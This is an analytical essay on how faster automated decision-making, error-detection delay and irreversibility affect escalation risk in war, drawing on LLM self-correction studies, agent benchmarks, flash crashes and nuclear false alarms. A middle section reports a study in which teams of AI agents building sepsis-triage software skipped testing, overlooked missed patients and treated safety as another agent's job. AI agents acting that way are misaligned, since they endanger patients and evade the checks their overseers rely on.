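Detection delay is the time between making an error and recognising it. If a human staff makes 10 decisions an hour and takes two hours to realise that it has placed a hostile unit in the wrong harbour, it makes 20 decisions in that time. An automated system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and detects the same error in 30 minutes makes 500. The system detects the error four times faster, but up to 25 times as many decisions rest on it. To match the staff, the system would have to detect the error within 72 seconds.

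Some of those decisions may not involve the harbour. If only 4% of the system's 500 decisions use the unit's location, 20 rest on the error, which is no more than for a staff that used the location in every decision.

### Computation and waiting

Part of the delay in detecting an error is computation, such as comparing two reports or re-examining an image. The rest is waiting for new evidence, such as another satellite image, an assessment of what a strike destroyed, or an opponent's reply to a message. AI can greatly shorten the computation but often can't shorten the wait.

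In the example, the staff may have spent 90 minutes on analysis and 30 minutes waiting for a new image. Software that does the analysis almost instantly still has to wait for the image, so making it even faster only increases the number of decisions it makes in the meantime.

| | Staff | System | Even faster system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions an hour | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Analysis | 90 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
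| Wait for a new image | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decisions made before detection | 20 | 500 | 5,000 |

A force can shorten some waits, for instance by keeping a drone over the harbour, and software can help choose which places to recheck first. The force has less control over how soon an opponent replies, which may depend on a meeting in another capital.

The force could also limit how many decisions depend on unconfirmed information. If it let no more than 40 decisions an hour use the unit's location until a second image arrived, at most 20 would depend on the error. The other 960 decisions an hour could go ahead at full speed. This requires software that records which decisions depend on which judgements, and a commander willing to hold back on the targets that seem most urgent.

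### When quick corrections make an error worse

Suppose a gun crew's shells are landing 600 metres short. A spotter's report on each shell takes a minute to arrive, but the crew fires and adjusts its aim every ten seconds. After the first report, the crew adds 600 metres. The next five reports describe shells fired before this adjustment, so the crew adds another 600 metres each time. By the time it learns that the first corrected shell landed on target, the gun is aimed 3,000 metres too far.

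Control theory, the mathematics of systems that adjust themselves, gives a limit for this kind of mistake. In the simplest model, a system corrects its error at a rate of K times the error it observed T minutes ago. K is the gain, or how strongly the system reacts, and T is the delay. The error dies away only if:

K × T < π/2, or about 1.57

K × T is roughly how many times over the system corrects an error before the effect of its first correction is visible. The system may overshoot even when K × T is below the limit, but each swing is smaller than the last, whereas above the limit the swings grow. The gun crew corrects the full error six times a minute with a delay of one minute, so its K × T is 6. If it made only a tenth of the correction each time, K × T would be 0.6 and its aim would settle.

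The same limit applies to groups whose members keep adjusting towards one another, according to *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes* (2025). *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) credits the result to the engineers Olfati-Saber and Murray. In a group, K depends on how the members are connected. If every member adjusts towards every other, a group ten times as large can tolerate only a tenth of the delay.

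The formula can't be used to calculate a maximum safe tempo for war, because nobody can measure K for a military headquarters and a commander who sees the swings growing can stop and wait. It does show how faster computation can make a stable system unstable. If a force reacts more strongly or more often to evidence that arrives no sooner than before, K rises while T stays nearly the same.

### Can language models find their own mistakes?

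In 2023 the answer was mostly no. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Developers have since trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these behave differently.

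*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct their own apparent errors as well as a user's, by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. So they could correct the error but often didn't. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Reasoning models had only a small gap, and some did better with errors that appeared to be their own.

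*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, so that the work no longer looks like its own. Tsui's results suggest this would help only a little. Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that makes an error because it lacks knowledge often can't recognise the error for the same reason.

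Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models handled the first word almost perfectly, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, got the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the record of a model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. Larger models still had this problem, and telling models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

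Reasoning models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier record helped. A force could therefore keep one mistake from making the next more likely by using reasoning models or clearing the record, though neither would undo the first mistake.

More accurate models may be worse at correcting the errors they do make. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. After these corrections, GPT-3.5 would still have about 25% of its answers wrong, compared with 5% for the strongest model. All three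 models are now old.

### Recovery during long tasks

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 attempts by AI agents at tasks in software engineering, computer use and science. The agents ran on models from several leading developers, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each attempt. After that mistake, the agent failed to complete the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases it never noticed the mistake. An error message had usually alerted the agents that did notice. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

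AI agents' mistakes came in runs. In software engineering, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, but 40% were wrong after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Hard tasks may explain some of this difference, since they produce many mistakes whether or not the previous step was correct. In 84% of failed attempts in these two fields, the last step looked correct, so a supervisor who checked only that step would have missed the failure.

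Recovery depended heavily on feedback. In software engineering, agents overlooked their own error in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because tests exposed errors and confirmed repairs. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no comparable way to confirm a repair. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast suggests that a good external test helps agents recover more than awareness of their own mistakes does.

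Asking another model to find the mistake is not yet a good substitute for such a test. The researchers gave six leading models the records of these attempts, and the best located the first mistake in less than a third of them. Scout, a much smaller model they trained for this purpose, did better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on one set of computer-use tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A force could use this method to choose among draft plans, but not among completed strikes, because it can't undo them.

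### A million steps without an error

Another approach is to check every step before taking it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, along with the current position, the previous move and the strategy for solving the puzzle. They collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted because these were often signs of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

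If each answer has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a wrong answer wins such a vote only about once in a billion moves. The votes can run at the same time, so checking costs money but adds little time. It also stops errors before later moves depend on them. For work that divides into small, well-defined steps, this comes close to the best case, where checking speeds up as much as deciding.

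However, the method depends on errors being mostly random. When the researchers ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. An ambiguous radar track may mislead every copy of a model in the same way, and the copies would then agree on the wrong answer. The researchers also gave the model a correct strategy and an exact description of the board. Meyerson and colleagues present their result as a test of carrying out a plan, and leave the harder problem of devising one to future work.

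### Detecting an error is not the same as reversing it

A military command orders a drone to fire, and the radio link fails before the drone confirms. Resending the order is safe if the drone never received it, but may cause a second strike if the drone has already fired.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents recover from errors in office tasks, such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money, by making one request in each task fail. In one set of tests, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents using the simplest recovery method repeated any failed request up to three times. They recovered in 78% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when the request had failed before taking effect, but in only 21% when it had taken effect and the confirmation was lost. In the second case, they often failed because they had made the same payment or change twice.

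On four tasks, checking before repeating a request raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43% to 75%. Making every receiving system able to recognise and ignore a repeated request helped even more, with agents recovering in 97% of the full set of tasks. A drone could likewise ignore a second copy of the same order. Requests that failed halfway were the hardest to repair. On the same four tasks, simply repeating them never worked, and checking first worked in 26% of attempts, with every success on one task. On the other three, the agent either could not see what had gone wrong or had no way to repair it.

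*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of an agent's working record and its environment, so that the agent can return to a point before a mistake and try again with what it has learned. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a similar idea and reports an improvement of up to 6.57 percentage points in average success. Both methods need an environment that the software can restore. A military force could restore a target database or an unsent order, but it couldn't undo an opponent's belief that an attack has begun.

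### Checking within teams of agents

A force is likely to divide work between several agents. One might identify contacts, another rank them and a third assign weapons. Using more agents can reduce the chance of noticing a mistake.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the test measured how the agents balanced safety against cost. Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided up the work.

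With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1, both older models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make the teams safer or more dangerous.

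Records of the sepsis task show that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Some agents treated the problem as another agent's job. The differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the average safety gap between teams and single agents, but for less of the gap in the news task.

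Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. This brought the teams close to the single agents in nearly every case. The study covered only Claude models. Some single agents also favoured cost over safety, so matching them does not guarantee a safe result.

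In the strait, each agent could do its own job correctly without any of them checking whether a ferry makes sense as a target. A safety lead with the power to stop the whole chain might check, but it might repeat their mistake unless it had evidence that the other agents lack.

### Which errors machines can correct at their own speed

Software can correct an error at its own speed if it has a test that is fast and independent of whatever caused the error. Such tests exist for failing code, illegal puzzle moves and sudden falls in a share price, which an exchange can detect and respond to by automatically halting trading. They also exist for some military errors, but not for many of those most likely to cause escalation.

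| Error | Possible test | Correction at machine speed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aim point lies outside the authorised area | Compare it with a stored boundary | Yes |
| Software gives one aircraft's track number to another | Compare the track with a separate radar | Usually, if the second radar has a clear view |
| A military building has become a school | Find a recent image or local report | Only if somebody has already collected one |
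| A strike hits the wrong people | Assess the damage | No, the assessment comes after the strike |
| The opponent takes a limited strike for the start of a larger attack | Observe or ask the opponent | No |

A fast check that isn't independent can be worse than no check, because it makes an error look confirmed. Software could check a target against a database thousands of times a second, but if the database is out of date, as it probably was before the strike on the school in Minab, every check will give the same wrong answer.

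As machines get better at correcting errors that can be tested for quickly, a growing share of the remaining damage comes from errors that take longer to detect. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and 100 errors a day. It detects 90 of the errors within a second and the other ten after half an hour, when new images arrive. Added together, the delays allow about 25 further decisions for the quick errors and 5,000 for the slow ones. Detecting the quick errors in half a second would reduce the total by about 12, while receiving the images five minutes sooner would reduce it by more than 800.

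## What happened to errors when financial markets moved to machine speed?

An exchange that automatically halts trading after a sudden fall in price corrects an error at machine speed. Financial markets also show what happens without such a rule. They are the best-documented case of automated systems competing with one another, because exchanges log every order and regulators can inspect the logs of all the firms involved.

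### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account at length and add their own analysis of the trading records. (The two works are not fully independent, since the regulators drew partly on an early version of the study.)

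The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

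High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought the futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

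By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders on the exchange had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of the company that owns the exchange, testified to the Senate that in about the last half-second, sales of only 1,100 contracts pushed the index price down 12.75 points, or more than 1%.

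That drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The pause covered only the futures. Shares kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped, as the exchange's owner, CME Group, told Congress. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if a share fell below a set price, and there were hardly any buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

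Futures and shares had moved almost together until the pause, then diverged. That is reasonable evidence that the pause helped, even though CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard and the fall might have ended anyway.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. According to a presentation of *The Flash Crash*, they traded the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. Like the radar and the jammer in the disputed strait, the programs did what their owners had built them to do, and the failure came from how they acted together.

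### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In July 2012 it updated the software that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer had received all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and never retested Power Peg.

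A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

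Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. While they searched, the system kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began making the same mistake. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight made about 1,500 unintended trades a second. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, to a total of roughly $6.65 billion. They collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If it had, the limit would have stopped the system in about a second, assuming the positions grew evenly.

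So quick detection was not enough, because most of the damage came after people had noticed that something was wrong, while they were looking for the cause. The futures exchange paused trading without knowing who was selling or why, whereas Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. Stopping would have meant turning customers away. The SEC found that the staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system.

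Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders too.

### Do fast traders calm extreme price moves or worsen them?

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves in large American shares in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency traders traded against these moves, buying as prices fell and selling as they rose. There was little evidence that these traders caused the moves.

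But fast traders had this calming effect only when a single share was moving sharply. When several shares did so at once, they added to the pressure on balance. A likely reason is that a firm buying many falling shares soon reaches its risk limit. These limits protect each firm, but if many firms reach them together, the market loses buyers while prices are still falling.

Kirilenko and colleagues describe how an ordinary habit of high-frequency traders became harmful during the flash crash. These traders often take the last few contracts available at the current price just before it changes. In calm markets, this brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds and has little other effect. During the crash, it used up the remaining buy orders sooner.

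Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, studied the fastest crashes. They used the sequence of price changes to find when each crash began and ended, instead of dividing the day into fixed intervals. A ten-second interval can contain both a crash and its rebound, so buying after the fall can hide selling during it. They too found no evidence that high-frequency traders start these crashes, but found that the traders make them worse.

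Firms that mainly trade for clients are also involved. They appeared to drive the extreme moves in smaller crashes and surges in British shares in 2014 and 2015, according to research by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA. Some of them had technology similar to that of specialist high-frequency firms.

These studies suggest that fast trading absorbs many isolated shocks but is least dependable when shocks coincide. An armed force that judged its automated systems by their behaviour in isolated incidents could likewise overestimate their reliability in a crisis.

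### Trading halts and their side effects

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band blocks a single trade at an absurd price without closing the market, and the pause gives buyers time to return.

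Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction. In the auction, the exchange collects orders and matches them together, so being a millisecond faster than a rival brings no advantage.

How long a trading pause should last depends on what traders need to find out. A committee advising American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Programs may be able to send new orders within five seconds, but people need longer to check whether a news report is true.

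A trading halt can also bring on the fall it is meant to contain. If traders know that the market will close after a 7% fall, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 5% or 6%, and their sales push the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Theoretical models predict it, though evidence from real markets is mixed.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the 7% limit about a minute after reopening from the first pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down, so the rule did not cause the whole fall, but the rush to sell after reopening is what the magnet effect would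 produce.

### A crash without a common halt

On 10 October 2025, after news about American tariffs, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply on many exchanges that had no shared rule for halting trading. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices through perpetual futures, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. When such a trader's collateral runs short, the exchange's software closes the position automatically. If it does this by selling, the price may fall further and other traders' collateral may run short too.

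Cryptocurrency exchanges closed $19.1 billion of positions in 24 hours, according to Stéphane Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group. Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency newsletter, notes that the market had no systemwide pause to give buyers time to return. On Binance, one of the largest exchanges, the price of the Cosmos token briefly appeared to drop from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent.

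The crash still ended quickly on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) found that 88% of the forced selling there took place within 30 minutes, and that each dollar of forced selling led to only about 10 to 20 cents more. One reason is that Hyperliquid's emergency mechanism absorbed 63% of the forced selling outside the public market, where it did not lower the price further.

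This protection also harmed some traders on the winning side. When losing traders cannot cover their losses, an exchange may close winning traders' positions, a step called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Binance and other large exchanges did the same. A trader who held such a position to offset losses elsewhere could lose that hedge just when it was needed. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* advises firms to check an exchange's auto-deleveraging rules before relying on that exchange.

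Jenna Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, calls the day a stress test that the market broadly passed. Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, so she has an interest in that conclusion. Hyperliquid's data partly support it, but they cover only one exchange, and we cannot tell from one crash how much smaller the losses would have been with a common halt. The crash does show that automatic limits can work without a central authority, at least where each exchange controls all the trading on its own system.

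### What carries over to conflict

Without anyone else's agreement, a military can adopt the safeguard that Knight lacked. For instance, it could set a missile battery to stop after a certain number of launches in a minute until a person restarts it, even if no one knows what has gone wrong. This limit would contain a software fault, but it would also stop the battery during a real mass attack, and an enemy who learned the number could send enough decoys to trigger the stop before attacking.

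The pause in the flash crash is harder to copy in war. An exchange stops everyone at once, so no trader has to trust a rival to stop too. Trading firms accept this because they all want a working market the next day, and because the exchange can disconnect any firm that refuses. Two hostile forces may both want to avoid a wider war, but neither can be sure that the other has paused, and one that pauses alone may lose ships. The magnet effect could also be worse, because commanders who expected an agreed halt to begin at a certain level of violence would have a reason to strike their most important targets before it did.

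Markets also partly correct themselves. Anyone who buys a sound share at 60% below its usual price can expect to profit, and the purchase helps to restore the price. Nobody gets a similar reward for reversing a mistaken attack. Other governments may try to mediate, but mediation takes hours or days.

Regulators investigating the 2010 flash crash could examine records from all the firms involved, and still took almost five months to publish their explanation. After a clash between automated forces, each government would have only its own logs and might have to decide within minutes whether the other side had meant to attack.

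The comparison with financial markets exaggerates the danger in one respect. Prices can collapse in half a second, but ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, and a battery eventually runs out of missiles. Cyber operations, however, come closer to the speed of trading.

The harm from a market error is also mostly financial and, unlike a missile strike, can sometimes be reversed. Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes probably do little to impair the basic work of markets. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of 6 May because a trade is an entry in a ledger, but Knight still had to bear the loss on its unwanted shares.

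## Why does irreversibility turn decision speed into escalation risk?

A navy can't undo a missile strike on an airliner the way a financial exchange can cancel a trade. But most military actions can still be stopped for some time after the decision to take them. A bomber can turn back until it releases its weapons, and a boarding party can stay on its own ship. An action's commit point is the moment after which nobody can call it back, and its correction window is the time between the decision and that point.

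A mistake can generally widen a conflict only if no one corrects it before the action becomes irreversible. If someone discovers it before then, it usually leads to only some wasted fuel and embarrassment.

### The race between detection and commitment

Suppose that an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light in any given minute, and that the average detection delay is T. If the correction window is W, then:

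share of errors that slip through = exp(−W/T)

This is another way of writing e^(−W/T). The table uses an average detection delay of ten minutes.

| Correction window | Errors that slip through | Error rate needed to match a 30-minute window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 5% | Unchanged |
| 10 minutes | 37% | About 1/7 as high |
| 1 minute | 90% | About 1/18 as high |
| 10 seconds | 98% | About 1/20 as high |

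The share depends only on the ratio of W to T. A force that cut its window from 30 minutes to one minute could keep the share at 5% if it discovered errors in 20 seconds on average. Software can detect an aim point outside the authorised area that quickly, but not an error that only the next satellite image will reveal.

The share of errors that get through can't exceed 100%, so in this example losing the window entirely cancels at most a 20-fold improvement in accuracy. A system that errs a hundredth as often as the staff would still let through fewer errors if it made no more decisions than they did. But if the staff had a 60-minute window to begin with, they would let through only one error in 400, and losing the window would cancel a 400-fold improvement.

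A faster decision shortens the time available to catch an error only if the force also acts sooner. Suppose a ship has until 12:10 to fire at an approaching aircraft, and software identifies the aircraft at 12:00 instead of 12:04. If the captain still waits until 12:10, the time available to catch an error grows from six minutes to ten, and the share of errors that go uncaught falls from 55% to 37%. If the ship fires at 12:00, every error goes uncaught because there is no time to check the identification.

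Real errors don't come to light at a constant rate. If the only evidence is a satellite image due in 30 minutes, extending the window from 29 to 31 minutes could raise the share of errors caught from none to all. Some errors, such as an outdated entry in a database that nobody rechecks, would go unnoticed however long the window was.

### Three false alarms

Nuclear early warning can test the model because analysts have estimated how long officers need to resolve an alarm and how long leaders have to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the procedure at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. When one sensor system indicates an attack, officers hold a missile display conference and investigate. If a second system also indicates an attack, they hold a threat assessment conference. Only a high-confidence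 warning leads to a missile attack conference, where the president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a response.

In November 1979, NORAD's computers signalled a Soviet launch after a technician mixed up a war-game simulation with live operations, according to Common Dreams (2016). The Arms Control Association reports that the United States put its bombers and missiles on full alert and sent up the "doomsday plane", an airborne command post for emergencies. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected any missiles.

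On 3 June 1980, a 3 a.m. telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. NORAD's computers were reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. By Brzezinski's account, he learned the alarm was false one minute before he planned to call Carter and recommend retaliation. The sensors had again detected no missiles, and the number on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack. Common Dreams gives the usual explanation, a defective computer chip, while the Arms Control Association blames simulation software, which was the cause of the 1979 false alarm.

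The third alarm came in September 1983, and Stanislav Petrov judged it to be false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the computer apparently sent the alarm up the whole chain of command automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment, although many accounts credit him with keeping it from his superiors. The satellite's software had reported several launches, and an equipment check found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve many more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

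In each case, people had evidence that did not depend on the part that had failed. Computer faults caused the two American alarms, so people could detect the error by checking the sensors. A satellite software fault caused the Soviet one, and the officers needed the picture and their own judgement to recognise it.

These alarms may have been less dangerous than they sound. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, drawing on a Senate report from October 1980, calls claims that the NORAD alarms nearly started a nuclear war "greatly exaggerated". Podvig thinks the Soviet command would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false even without Petrov.

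In Podvig's view, the Soviet leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm an attack. The correction window would therefore have lasted until the supposed missiles were due to land, when the lack of explosions would have exposed the mistake.

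In January 1978, Soviet officers resolved another alarm with less time to spare. A commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The site sent out a warning of a missile attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

### How often would an alarm outlast the window?

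In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they were willing to launch on warning, before any missile had landed. Assuming that both superpowers would adopt this policy in a serious crisis, they used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate that one severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

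That result does not include the likelihood of a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk per year. They put the most likely frequency of a US-Russian crisis at one in 50 years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year. It held two threat assessment conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four. No missile attack conference is known to have taken place in the United States.

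Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolving a first-level alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, with a possible range of one to six. They also assumed that resolution times follow the same exponential pattern as in the formula above. Putting their most likely decision times for a crisis into that formula gives these shares:

| Apparent attack | Time to decide | Alarms still unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
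| Land-based missiles fired at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles fired at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles fired at the United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles fired at Russia | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

At the average rate for 1977–1983, about 12 of these alarms would occur in a 30-day crisis. If they all looked like land-based missiles heading for the United States, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one would remain unresolved when time ran out. If they all looked like submarine-launched missiles, about five would remain unresolved. In both cases, the sensors would make the same number of errors and the officers would investigate them just as quickly.

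An unresolved alarm leads to a launch only if leaders believe it and decide to act on it. After allowing for this, Barrett and colleagues estimated the mean annual risk of a launch in response to a false alarm at about 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

More time to decide greatly reduced the estimated risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% if only crises are dangerous, with no change in the number of false alarms or the time needed to resolve them. Reducing the number of false alarms also lowered the estimate, but less than proportionally, mainly because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers reliably dismiss them, which raises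 the estimated danger of each remaining alarm. We therefore can't conclude from the model that time matters more than accuracy.

The absolute figures deserve little confidence. NORAD stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the data are more than 40 years old. Nobody has faced a missile attack conference in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues allowed any probability from 0 to 100% that leaders would then launch. For calm times they relied on one case, in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm and President Boris Yeltsin supposedly considered a response. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear command terminal that day. Dropping the case would raise the estimated risk, because it enters the model as evidence of restraint.

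Barrett and colleagues considered 37 years without such a launch, which by the 3/n rule suggests only that the risk is below about 8% a year. They also assume in their model that Russian procedures resemble American ones, including a readiness to launch before missiles land. If the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before launching, as Podvig argues, the model overstates the Soviet share of the risk. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launching on warning, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedures have not changed.

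### The Chinese ship and flight PS752

Slow-moving targets leave more time for a decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a false report spread through the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces made plans to intercept the ship.

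The public account of the incident rests on four unnamed sources who told CNN about the planned interception, in a story quoted by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

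According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command reportedly asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard format, so the report looked like any other. The analyst's trust in the answer resembles automation bias.

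Officials examined the underlying intelligence only shortly before the operation, and called it off. It isn't publicly known what prompted them, but they may have looked more closely because a serious step was imminent. If so, the model's constant chance of discovery is too pessimistic for grave actions that people prepare step by step. A force that automated those steps might remove the point at which somebody asks where the information came from.

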